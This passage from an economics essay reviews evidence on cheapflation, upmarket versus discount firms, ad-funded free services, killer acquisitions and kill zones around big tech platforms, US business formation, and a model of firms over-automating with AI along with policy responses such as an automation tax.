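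Sangani's explanation accounts for the swings in the gap but not its average size, because he sets the average of his prediction equal to the actual average. Jaravel's slower trend could therefore continue beneath those swings. But the episode after 2020 is poor evidence that companies turned away from poorer shoppers, because Sangani found no extra rise in the price of cheap brands in those years once he allowed for prices rising by the same number of cents across brands.

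The Minneapolis Fed's *Recipe for cheapflation* describes work by Simon Mongey and Michael Waugh that attributes more of the price increases to customers' behavior. Households had much more cash in the pandemic and became less careful about prices, which let sellers charge more. If Mongey and Waugh are right, cheap goods rose in price partly because the people who buy them had more money.

Evidence from Britain suggests that the American trend may not be general. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2025), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, finds that the top tenth of British households by spending faced inflation 7.4 points lower than the bottom tenth during the surge. The 2026 version adds that the prices of cheap and expensive varieties had grown at about the same rate in earlier periods. Jaravel's mechanism implies that expensive varieties should already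 have been getting relatively cheaper, at least if demand for them was growing faster.

The effect of demand on prices also depends on the time span. Orchard (2025), in *Non-homothetic Demand Shifts and Inflation Inequality*, found that in every US recession since 1959 households shifted spending towards necessities and the relative prices of necessities rose. Over a few months, more demand means higher prices because factories cannot expand quickly, but over ten years new firms can enter and the effect can reverse.

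The mechanism can also favour poorer customers. Between 2019 and 2025, wages grew faster for low-paid American workers than for high-paid ones. Dube, in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, puts the difference at 6.2 percentage points, or 4.8 after allowing for the higher inflation low earners faced. If firms follow growth, some should have found low-paid customers more attractive in those years.

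### Premium seats and discount shops

Several industries seem to have moved upmarket since the pandemic. In 2019, Delta Air Lines earned about $15 billion from premium tickets and $22 billion from its main cabin. In the last quarter of 2025, premium tickets brought in slightly more, at about $5.7 billion against $5.6 billion. Spirit Airlines, which sold some of the cheapest tickets in the country, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025. But Spirit also had grounded engines, heavy debts and a merger that a court had blocked, so a shortage of poorer passengers was at most part of its trouble.

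In 2025 JPMorgan Chase raised the annual fee on its Sapphire Reserve credit card from $550 to $795, and American Express raised the fee on its Platinum card from $695 to $895. Both added perks. These are cases of the price effect, in which firms earn more from customers who will pay more, but adding benefits such as better airport lounges to an existing card hardly creates a new market.

Rising car prices are only limited evidence that firms design for richer customers, because most of the rise matches general inflation. The average price of a new car in the United States rose from about $39,000 at the end of 2019 to more than $50,000 in September 2025, according to the car-pricing firm Kelley Blue Book. Consumer prices in general rose by about 26 percent over that period, which would have taken $39,000 to about $49,000. Buyers were also rushing to get a tax credit on electric cars, which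 tend to be expensive, before it ended that September.

Other firms were competing for people with little to spend. McDonald's brought back its cheaper "Extra Value Meals" in September 2025. Dollar General, which sells low-priced basics mostly in small towns, has more than 20,000 US stores and planned about 575 more for 2025. The German discount grocer Aldi planned to open about 225 US stores that year, its most in any year.

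Discount retail can also fail. Dollar Tree bought the Family Dollar chain in 2015 for about $9 billion, closed hundreds of its stores, and sold it in 2025 for about $1 billion. But Aldi and Dollar General are building shops, so firms in general have not given up on poorer customers. Discount stores are also an innovation that Jaravel's measure handles badly. Aldi keeps costs down by stocking far fewer products than a normal supermarket, so its customers gain from lower prices even though they have fewer barcodes to choose from.

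### Is a free user a customer?

The strongest counterexample comes from the technology firms themselves. Google's search engine, YouTube and Facebook are free to rich and poor users alike. In 2015 Facebook launched Facebook Lite, an app for cheap phones and slow connections, designed for people with low incomes, many of them in poor countries. Less than two years later, about 200 million people were using it.

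Facebook could offer its service for free because advertisers pay for it and one more user costs almost nothing to serve. But advertisers care how much money users have. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific.

Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement for shoes, and the shoemaker earns $20 on each pair. If ten of them buy a pair, the advertisement is worth up to $200 to the shoemaker. In a poorer audience where only two buy, it is worth up to $40. A platform that spends $5 on serving each audience will serve both, but if serving each audience costs $50, the platform loses money on the poorer one.

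AI assistants are closer to the second situation, because each answer takes more computing than a page of search results. But OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT since November 2022. In August 2025 it began selling a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees (a little under $5) a month, when its most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month. That October it reported about 800 million weekly users, of whom around one in twenty paid. In early 2026 it started testing advertisements on American users of the free and cheapest versions.

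The same firm sells an expensive version of its product and gives away a basic one, which is the opposite of what the luxury-seller model in the previous section predicts. Limits on free use help keep heavy users paying. Investors have been covering losses in the hope of later profits, so today's free service may be more generous than a lasting business could afford.

Technology firms build things that poor people use for free, so the claim that they ignore the poor is wrong if free users count as customers, as they should for that question. But free users count only partly when the question is whether customers' spending supports new markets. Advertisers value their attention because they, or other people in the audience, buy things elsewhere. If most people's incomes fell, advertisers would pay less and free services would have less revenue.

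Free users also have less influence over what a firm makes. The firm loses a sale when an unhappy paying customer leaves, but only some viewing time when a free user does, so it has a reason to build whatever holds people's attention. Advertising can only pay for things that cost very little to provide to one more person, such as a video or a search, but not a flat or a visit to the dentist.

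## Do dominant technology firms keep newcomers out of new markets?

Outsiders often have a stronger motive than established firms to launch a cheap version of a product, but those firms can buy the outsiders, block their access to customers or hire away their engineers. If the largest technology firms do this often, fewer new markets could open, even in a country where everyone has plenty to spend.

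### Buying a rival to shut it down

Suppose a drug company earns $100 million a year from the only treatment for a disease, and a start-up is working on a rival drug. Finishing it would cost the equivalent of $20 million a year. The new drug would earn $40 million a year and cut the old drug's profit to $50 million. The start-up would gain $20 million a year by finishing, so it carries on.

If the drug company owned both drugs, they might earn $110 million together. That is only $10 million more than it earns now, so it would not spend $20 million to finish the new one. It would still want to buy the start-up, because a competitor would cost it $50 million a year. Both sides would gain from a sale at any price worth between $20 million and $50 million a year, but patients would never get the second drug.

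In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such deals among more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. Buyers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue developing overlapping projects than other projects they acquired. In the simplest comparison, about 14 of every 100 overlapping projects made recorded progress in a given year after the sale, compared with about 18 of every 100 non-overlapping ones.

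Several innocent explanations fit the data badly. The gap was larger among start-ups with only one drug, which is hard to explain if buyers were simply keeping a start-up's best projects and dropping the rest. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, so buyers probably didn't want the scientists more than the drug. The overlapping projects had not been slowing down before the sale. The gap came mainly from markets with few competing drugs, where a new rival would cost the buyer most. Overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which firms must notify the US competition authorities.

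Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the drug industry acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year. They estimate that without these, the industry's rate of drug development would be more than 4 percent higher. They leave open whether society would be better off, because the hope of selling to a large company also encourages people to start drug projects.

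Technology firms discontinue many of the products they buy, but usually not to eliminate a competitor. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, studied 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued about 60 percent of the products under their original names, often after moving the technology or staff into their own services. Gautier and Lamesch found only one purchase that might have been a killer acquisition, meaning one made to shut down a potential competitor.

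In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) examined more than 1,000 start-up purchases by eight technology firms. Patenting in the start-ups' fields was usually rising before the purchase and generally kept rising afterwards. Other companies also cited the start-ups' patents more often. But patenting fell behind in fields where no further purchases followed.

These findings make it unlikely that most technology acquisitions are meant to shut down a product. They are weaker evidence about independent competitors, because a field's patents include the buyers' own. Only 17 percent of the start-ups Facebook bought and 23 percent of those Amazon bought had any patents, so patents cannot show what happened to most of the products.

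### The start-up that hopes to be bought

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for shares, usually get their money back when a start-up sells itself or lists on the stock market. A large firm that pays well for start-ups should therefore encourage people to found more of them. But others argue that the prospect of a sale can lower the price a start-up gets.

Suppose a new social app costs $10 million to fund and has a one-in-ten chance of success. If it succeeds, it is worth $60 million as an independent business and $150 million to the dominant platform. If the two sides split the gain from a sale equally, the price is $105 million.

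| Situation | Worth alone | Sale price | Average return on $10 million | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the sale | $60 million | None | $6 million | No |
| Sale allowed, early users try the app | $60 million | $105 million | $10.5 million | Yes |
| Sale allowed, early users wait | $20 million | $85 million | $8.5 million | No |

The last row is the idea behind *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020). In the paper's model, a new platform depends on enthusiasts who try it first and whose example brings in everyone else. Learning a new platform takes effort, so if enthusiasts expect the dominant platform to buy the newcomer and add its best features, they stay where they are and wait. The newcomer then has fewer users, would be worth less on its own, and has to accept a lower price when it sells. Venture capitalists anticipate this and invest elsewhere.

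Banning the sale doesn't help in this example, because the app is not worth funding as an independent business. A ban would help an app that could be worth more than $100 million on its own if early users took it seriously. Kamepalli and colleagues favour restricting such sales without banning them all. They also think that letting users of one platform reach users of another would help, since a newcomer would then not need a large user base of its own.

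Kamepalli and colleagues tested whether dominant firms keep newcomers out by studying the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after a purchase, similar start-ups' share of early-stage software funding fell by over 40 percent. After 178 other large software acquisitions, that share rose by over 40 percent. One possible explanation is that the founders had built these start-ups to sell to Google or Facebook and lost their likely buyer. But the drop was just as large among start-ups that were similar to the one bought but not close substitutes for it.

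Kamepalli and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. It covers only nine purchases, and the number of funding deals was already falling before those purchases. Four of the nine companies, including the advertising firm DoubleClick, complemented Google's services rather than competing with them, so they fit the model less well.

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, studied 744 product markets and acquisitions by six technology giants since 2002. In the five years after a giant first bought a company in a market, the entry of new firms fell by over 20 percent relative to similar markets, in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding also fell.

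The American part of this result could have another explanation. The markets that the giants bought into had more newcomers than the comparison markets beforehand and about the same number afterwards. This would also happen if the giants tend to buy into fashionable markets that later lose popularity on their own. Koski and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing markets in the same industry group that had been growing at similar rates. In Europe, entry was below the level in comparison markets after about six years, which is harder to explain this way.

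Other economists found the opposite. Bauer and Prado's *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups* reports that funding rises after a purchase but the effect fades after a few quarters. ITIF's *Big tech acquisition of tech start ups encourages greater venture capital activity* (2023), a commentary from a technology policy think tank, gives the numbers. Across 392 purchases, the number of venture deals in the same segment rose by 4.7, 7.0 and 6.1 percent in the next three quarters.

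Both findings could be right, since a high price may excite investors for a few months even if they avoid the market for years afterwards. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, gives a less convincing reply in its *Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital Funded Startups Report* (2026). It sees no sign of a European kill zone before 2021 because start-up activity was generally increasing, but total funding can grow while investors avoid the areas next to the big platforms.

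The purchases may also change what founders build. In a 2024 study cited by Koski and colleagues, Luise Eisfeld found that the chance of being bought attracts more newcomers to software markets but makes the newcomers less varied. Founders who want to sell to Google have a reason to make something that fits into Google's products, and such additions rarely create a new kind of market.

If large firms harm start-ups, stricter competition policy should make investors more willing to fund them. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) tests this using the US Justice Department's closure of several regional antitrust offices in 2013. Start-ups in the affected areas received about $683,000 less a year on average, a drop of 17 percent. But those offices mostly pursued price-fixing, so the result is of little use in judging acquisitions such as Facebook's purchase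 of Instagram.

### Defaults, data and staff

A newcomer with a good product may be unable to reach customers. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, other phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks, mostly to make its search engine the default on their products. These contracts covered about half of all American searches, and most people never change a default.

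Being the default search engine also gave Google data. Engineers improve a search engine by studying which results people click, so the engine with the most users improves fastest. Neeva, a start-up founded by Google's former head of advertising, launched an ad-free search engine in 2021 and closed it in 2023.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. One reason he gave was that AI companies had attracted a lot of money and were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been for decades.

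In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for software that websites use to sell advertising space. Google had tied its products in the two markets together, so a rival that offered only one of them struggled to win customers. But she did not find Google's purchase of DoubleClick illegal in itself.

The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, Facebook's owner, to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spend much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. The ruling did not decide whether Instagram would have become a serious competitor on its own.

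TikTok shows that a newcomer can break into social media, but it had unusual resources. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, was already one of the world's most valuable private companies. ByteDance bought a competing app with millions of American users and spent heavily on advertising, some of it on Facebook. YouTube, which also competes with Facebook, belongs to Google. Facebook therefore failed to keep out other very large firms, but this is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could have done the same.

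A platform's owner can also discourage newcomers without buying them. Kamepalli and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wen and Zhu of apps for Google's Android phones. When Google seemed likely to launch a competing app, developers made fewer improvements to their own apps and raised their prices. They also moved their efforts to other kinds of app, so not all of the innovation was lost.

Large firms can also hire a start-up's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes tools for programmers, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up bought the rest of Windsurf within days, so the product survived.

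Hiring people away is normally good for them and for productivity, since the highest-paying firm often has the best use for them. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) presents a model in which this isn't always true, because a firm may buy a start-up for its staff partly to keep them from a competitor. But large firms struggle to keep these employees. Ederer and colleagues found that between half and just over 60 percent had left within three years, depending on how they counted. The start-ups' patents also attracted more new citations when more employees left, which suggests that the departing employees took their knowledge with them.

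### Fewer new firms since the 1980s

If dominant firms were shutting out newcomers on a large scale, the United States should have fewer new firms, and for a long time it did. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their co-authors found that new firms fell from about 12 percent of all US employers each year in the late 1980s to less than 8 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

The decline in US business dynamism probably had several causes. Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, compared possible causes in one model and concluded that the main one was a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. When followers find it harder to learn a leader's methods, the leader pulls ahead, faces less pressure to improve and can charge higher mark-ups, while potential entrants have further to catch up. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business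 Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, add that leading firms may hoard patents and other resources for innovation.

Decker and Haltiwanger's team found that a business that becomes more productive than its competitors now hires fewer extra people than it would have in the 1980s. Either higher costs of hiring and firing or weaker competition could explain this. The team also found that much of the decline before 2000 came from retailing, where chains replaced small shops, and that it spread to high technology only after 2000.

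Other economists attribute much of the decline in new firms to slower workforce growth rather than to dominant firms. When the workforce grows quickly, existing firms cannot hire everyone, and new firms open to employ the rest. American workforce growth slowed sharply from the 1980s because the last baby boomers had already found jobs and the number of women starting work had levelled off.

The decline was well under way when Google started in 1998, so the technology giants cannot have caused the first two decades of the decline. They could have contributed to the decline in high technology after 2000.

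### The rise in applications since 2020

The trend then turned, and US applications for new business tax numbers rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2025, according to *Business Applications* in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. Most of these businesses will never employ anyone, since the applicants include online sellers and freelancers. The Census Bureau expected 27,867 of the 501,609 applications in October 2026, or about one in eighteen, to lead to a business with paid employees within four quarters (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*).

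Between 2019 and 2025, applications rose by about 60 percent, but the number expected to become employers rose by only 22 percent. FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* shows an average of 27,300 projected employers a month in 2006, 20,100 in 2019 and 28,200 in the first ten months of 2026. The number has therefore recovered to its level before the financial crisis, but the population has grown by about 15 percent since 2006, so the rate per person is still roughly a tenth lower.

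The recent figures are forecasts, because as of June 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) had counted actual new employers only up to the end of 2023. According to *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also counted about 1.6 million more workplaces than the Census Bureau did by 2023. One reason is that the BLS includes a growing number of employers who provide services to elderly and disabled people.

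Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that dominant firms are closing off the economy in general. Most new firms are restaurants, builders, shops and clinics, which Google and Meta have little reason to keep out. The evidence for a kill zone concerns a much smaller group of start-ups that want to compete on or near the big platforms.

### Starting a firm with AI

AI should make entry easier, because a founder can now do some of the work that used to require a programmer, a designer and a bookkeeper. In a survey of 1,051 founders by Gusto, which sells payroll software, 60 percent of new owners had used AI to help launch their business (Terrazas, 2026, *2026 New Business Formation*). Applications from one-person firms rose by over 20 percent between early 2025 and mid-2026, according to Nasdaq Economic Institute research cited in Entrepreneur's *Business Formation Is Booming.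 What’s Driving the Surge?*

AI cannot explain the first part of the boom, which began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The timing fits the latest part better. The Census Bureau expected about 24,000 new employers a month in mid-2025 and has expected close to 28,000 or more in every month of 2026. But it bases these forecasts on how earlier applicants behaved. If AI lets more founders manage without staff, the forecasts will be too high, and new firms will create fewer jobs than they used to.

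Building AI models has become far more expensive. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, and a few companies attract most of the money for it. The data firm Crunchbase estimated that about half of the world's venture funding in 2025 went to AI companies. OpenAI's funding round in March 2025 was worth $40 billion, enough to give 4,000 start-ups $10 million each. Some of that money would not have gone to other start-ups anyway, because investors such as SoftBank wanted to make a few very large bets.

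Yet newcomers opened this market. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public before Google released a comparable product, although Google researchers had invented the method behind it. Google may have hesitated partly for the same reason as the drug company in the example, because an assistant that answers questions directly could take searches away from its advertising business.

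The newcomers needed the large technology firms' money and computers. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google also owns a stake. The Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that such deals can require AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and can make it harder for them to switch providers. Google has also moved towards minority stakes more broadly. According to *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025), it made about as many minority investments as acquisitions in 2010, but has since added more than 600 investments a year while buying fewer companies.

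A minority stake does not let the investor shut down a start-up's product, and it gives the investor a reason to want the product to succeed. When such a start-up opens a new market, part of the profit also goes to the shareholders of firms that were already the largest. For example, more than a quarter of any increase in OpenAI's value belongs to Microsoft.

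## Can many firms automating at once shrink the market they all sell to?

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo, written as if in June 2028, that looked back on a collapse of the American economy. The firm's founder, James Van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In their preface, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

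In the scenario, AI agents learn to do much white-collar work. Companies lay people off, earn record profits and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers buy less, sales weaken, and companies protect their profits by automating further. Van Geelen and Shah write that the process has "no natural brake". According to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Professionals who used to be the safest borrowers fall behind on their mortgages, and others take gig work, which lowers pay there too.

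Van Geelen and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", which they define as output that the national accounts include but that "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady, 2026, *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*).

Executives in this scenario might continue the layoffs even if they noticed that layoffs reduce the number of customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), published a month after the memo, uses a mathematical model to explain why. Every firm in the model knows that layoffs shrink the market, but each one loses only a small part of the sales that its own layoffs destroy.

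### Seven firms, one market

Suppose seven identical firms make the same product, and each has 100 tasks to do. A worker costs $100 per task. AI does the task equally well for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70 per task.

A worker who loses a task recovers $30 of the $100 in lost pay, through another job or benefits, and is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on this industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. The seven firms share all sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $5 and its six rivals lose the other $30. Economists call the rivals' loss a demand externality.

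Firms also pay to integrate AI, and they automate the easiest tasks first. Integration costs almost nothing for the first task and $1 more for each further task, reaching $65 for the 65th.

Automating one more task saves a firm $70 and loses it $5 of its own sales, so each firm automates until the fitting cost reaches $65, at 65 tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of sales lost among them and stop at 35 tasks.

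Falk and Tsoukalas write *s* for the saving per task, *l* for the industry's lost sales per task, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how quickly the fitting cost rises. Each firm then automates this share of its tasks:

(*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k*

The share that would give the firms the highest joint profit is:

(*s* − *l*) / *k*

The example uses the paper's illustrative values, with a wage of 1 in place of $100. The saving *s* is 0.7, *l* is 0.35 and *k* is 1, which gives 65 percent and 35 percent.

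| What all seven firms do | Saved by replacing workers, per firm | Sales lost, per firm | Fitting cost, per firm | Change in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Automate 35 tasks each | $2,450 | $1,225 | $613 | +$612 |
| Automate 65 tasks each | $4,550 | $2,275 | $2,113 | +$162 |

Workers lose much more than the firms do. The people who originally did one firm's 100 tasks earned $10,000 in total. They receive $7,550 if each firm automates 35 tasks and $5,450 if each automates 65.

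Knowing this does not help any single firm. If one firm automates only 35 tasks while the other six automate 65, its rivals' layoffs still reduce its sales, and its profit falls by $288 compared with a world without AI. If the other six stop at 35, a firm that automates 65 gains $1,062 instead of $612. Either way, a firm earns $450 more by automating 65 tasks than by automating 35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

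The trap in this example is milder than Citrini's spiral. Each firm ends up $162 better off than before AI arrived, though it misses most of its possible gain. If laid-off workers recover none of their pay, however, the industry loses $50 of sales per automated task, each firm automates about 63 tasks, and each firm's profit falls by about $720.

### Why a monopolist avoids the trap

If one firm owned the whole industry, it would bear all $35 of the lost sales and stop at 35 tasks. With two firms, each would automate about 52. With 100 firms, each would automate almost 70, and nearly all the profit from automating would disappear.

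So in this model the problem arises in industries with many competitors rather than in dominant technology firms. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and banks' back offices, where many companies are introducing similar tools at the same time.

The monopolist's good behaviour depends on the industry's own workers buying a large part of what it makes, as they do in the model. Apple's employees are a tiny fraction of its more than a billion customers. If it replaced every employee with AI, it would lose a tiny share of its sales, and nearly all the damage would fall on shops, landlords and restaurants near its offices. A firm can therefore dominate its own market and still ignore the effect of its layoffs on other markets.

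The model also leaves out the companies that sell the AI, a role that large technology firms would fill. In the example, each firm pays $1,950 a year for AI to do 65 tasks, and that money leaves the industry. A supplier with enough market power might charge $60 per task instead of $30. The saving per task would drop to $40, and each firm would automate only 35 tasks. An AI monopoly could therefore slow automation to the level that is best for the firms' joint profit, but its shareholders would keep the extra $30 per task.

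Better AI makes the trap worse in the model. If an AI system produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals also takes some of their customers. Every firm tries this, so none gains market share, but they all automate more than they otherwise would.

### Basic income, profit taxes and a tax on automation

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes what they gain or lose from automating one more task, which several popular proposals do not do.

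| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61 | 35 |
| Laid-off workers recover 80 percent of their pay | 69 | 60 |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35 | 35 |

A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job. It raises sales by a fixed sum, which protects living standards and profits, but a firm receives its share of that sum however many tasks it automates. Higher profits may attract new firms into the industry. Each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost to automation, so the basic income could slightly increase automation.

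A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that keeps 80 cents of each dollar of profit makes the same choice as one that keeps the whole dollar, because the choice that maximises profit also maximises 80 percent of it. The government could still spend the revenue on something useful, such as retraining people.

Giving workers shares in their firm helps a little, because part of the profit returns to the industry as spending. But workers spend half their money elsewhere, so even if they received all the profits, each firm would still automate 61 tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily for this purpose, because its workers would spend only 50 cents of each dollar in the industry, and the firm would get back about 7 cents in sales.

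If retraining lets laid-off workers recover 80 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, each automated task costs the industry only $10 in sales. Firms automate slightly more tasks, but the number that would maximize their joint profit rises much more, from 35 to 60, so the excess shrinks from 30 tasks to about 9. If workers moved into jobs that paid better than their old ones, automating would increase rival firms' sales, and each firm would automate too little.

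An agreement among the firms to slow down would be hard to enforce. If six of the seven agreed, they would automate 40 tasks each, while the seventh would still automate 65. Any of the six could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, and rivals cannot easily see how much of a company's work AI does.

A tax of $30 on each automated task charges a firm for the sales it takes from its rivals. The firm now gains $70 per task, loses $5 of its own sales and pays $30 in tax, so it stops automating when the fitting cost reaches $35. Each firm would pay $1,050 in tax, which would leave it worse off than with no tax unless the government returned the money. With an equal refund, each firm gets the full $612 gain. The tax need not be exact, since a tax of $20 would still recover $400 of the $450 that each firm loses by automating too much.

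An automation tax would be harder to put into practice than it looks in the model. A tax office would have to decide what counts as an automated task when, for example, a programmer writes half the code and an AI system writes the rest. Companies could also move the work to countries without the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that governments might have to coordinate, or charge the tax at the border as some do for carbon. Even if only an automation tax fully solves this problem, a government might still prefer a basic income because it wants nobody to be poor.

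### If the owners spend their profits

The baseline model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, which makes the loss of sales as large as it can be. This assumption matters because the money that firms save on wages goes to someone who could spend it, as with the bakery's owner.

In the example, each automated task takes $70 from workers and adds $70 to profits, before the fitting cost. Ignoring that cost, sales do not fall if owners, like workers, spend half of any extra income in the industry. Because the fitting cost leaves owners with less to spend, they would need to spend about 81 cents of each dollar of profit in the industry to keep its sales from falling.

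But firms would still automate too much at that point. The table shows what happens as owners spend more.

| Part of each dollar of profit that owners spend in the industry | Tasks each firm automates | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 35 |
| 50 cents | 61 | 35 |
| 81 cents | 54 | 35 |
| The whole dollar | 35 | 35 |

When owners spend 81 cents of each dollar, the industry's sales are the same as before AI, but they would have been higher if each firm had stopped at 35 tasks. The level of automation that maximizes joint profit doesn't depend on how much owners spend, because owners as a group cannot get richer by buying from their own firms. Automating each task still saves $70 and removes $35 of workers' spending. Firms stop over-automating only when owners spend all their earnings in the industry, which no real group of owners does.

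Whether total spending falls depends on how much owners spend and invest compared with workers, and evidence on American saving suggests that the difference may be small. Even if total spending holds steady, firms in some industries could still automate more than is good for their joint profit, depending on how many of them share the damage.

### Lower sales or lower prices?

The lost sales are measured in dollars. In the basic version of the model, AI makes as much per task as a worker does, so the seven firms always produce 700 units in total. If people spend fewer dollars on all 700 units, the price must have fallen.

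Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration also includes buyers outside the industry, who spend $100,000. The industry's workers spend $35,000, so total sales are $135,000, or $193 for each of the 700 units sold. After each firm has automated 65 tasks, the industry still makes and sells 700 units, but total sales fall to about $119,000 and the price falls 12 percent to $170.

At the lower price, a worker who kept a job and still spends $50 on the product gets 13 percent more of it. Outside buyers, whose incomes have not changed, also get more for their money. So the $15,925 that the firms lose in sales is a gain for their customers. Laid-off workers are still much worse off, because each now spends $15 and gets about a third as much as before.

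This weakens the claim that everybody loses. Joint profit is a poor measure of what is good for society, because seven firms that secretly agreed to raise their prices would also increase their joint profit, and competition authorities fine firms for doing that. When they discuss more productive AI, Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring in dollars understates what consumers gain from lower prices. It also understates that gain in their basic version, in which AI is no more productive than a worker.

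Falling prices can still do damage if people owe money. A household with a $2,000 monthly mortgage payment owes the same amount after wages and prices fall. If the people who lose income have large debts, they may have to cut their spending sharply, and some will default.

### One industry and one period

The model describes a single industry at a single moment. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it therefore underestimates the problem, since laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. This is true, but customers who pay less for the product can spend the savings in other industries. A model with several industries would have to include both effects, and it is not obvious which is larger.

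In a single-period model, laid-off workers also have no time to find better jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that workers recover more of their income as they retrain and as new occupations appear, so the right tax would shrink over time. In the other direction, firms cannot easily undo an investment in AI, and a firm that waits to see what its rivals do may lose customers for good.

A central bank or government that reacts to falling sales would change the result much more. If it replaced every dollar of sales that automation destroyed, *l* would be zero. Each firm would automate 70 tasks, which would also maximize their joint profit. The trap therefore requires both competition and lost spending that nobody replaces. A central bank cannot replace lost spending for a single industry, but it can do so roughly for a whole economy while it has room to cut interest rates.

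### Three replies to Citrini

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, responds to the memo. His simplest objection is to the term Ghost GDP, because, as Say pointed out, all output is somebody's income. In the scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent. Albrecht calls this a massive shift, but one towards the owners of capital, and the memo itself describes technology companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

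This is a good reply to Van Geelen and Shah, whose definition of Ghost GDP cannot be right as accounting. But it does not refute the layoff trap, in which the industry's sales and dollar income fall together. The accounts still balance, as they do in a depression, when output and income are both low. Falk and Tsoukalas's extension partly addresses where the owners' money goes, but it counts only what they spend in the industry, not what they invest elsewhere.

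Albrecht also argues that prices slow the spiral. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it, and lower wages make it less attractive to replace workers. Falk and Tsoukalas already address the point about wages with a version of their model in which pay falls by half a percent for every 1 percent of tasks that firms automate. Firms then automate 44 percent of tasks instead of 65, but the level that would maximize their joint profit also falls, to 26 percent. Workers who keep their jobs earn 22 percent less, so the slowdown comes partly from making workers poorer.

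In the model, people's spending in the industry depends only on their incomes, so cheaper services never lead them to spend more there. This assumption is reasonable for bread but poor for something like legal advice, which many people would buy for the first time if it cost $20.

Albrecht's third argument is about comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they give up least to do. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. In one hour, AI could do 10 human hours' worth of care or 100 human hours' worth of coding, so it gives up 10 hours' worth of coding for each hour's worth of care. A person gives up only one hour of coding, so people should do the caring even though AI is better at it.

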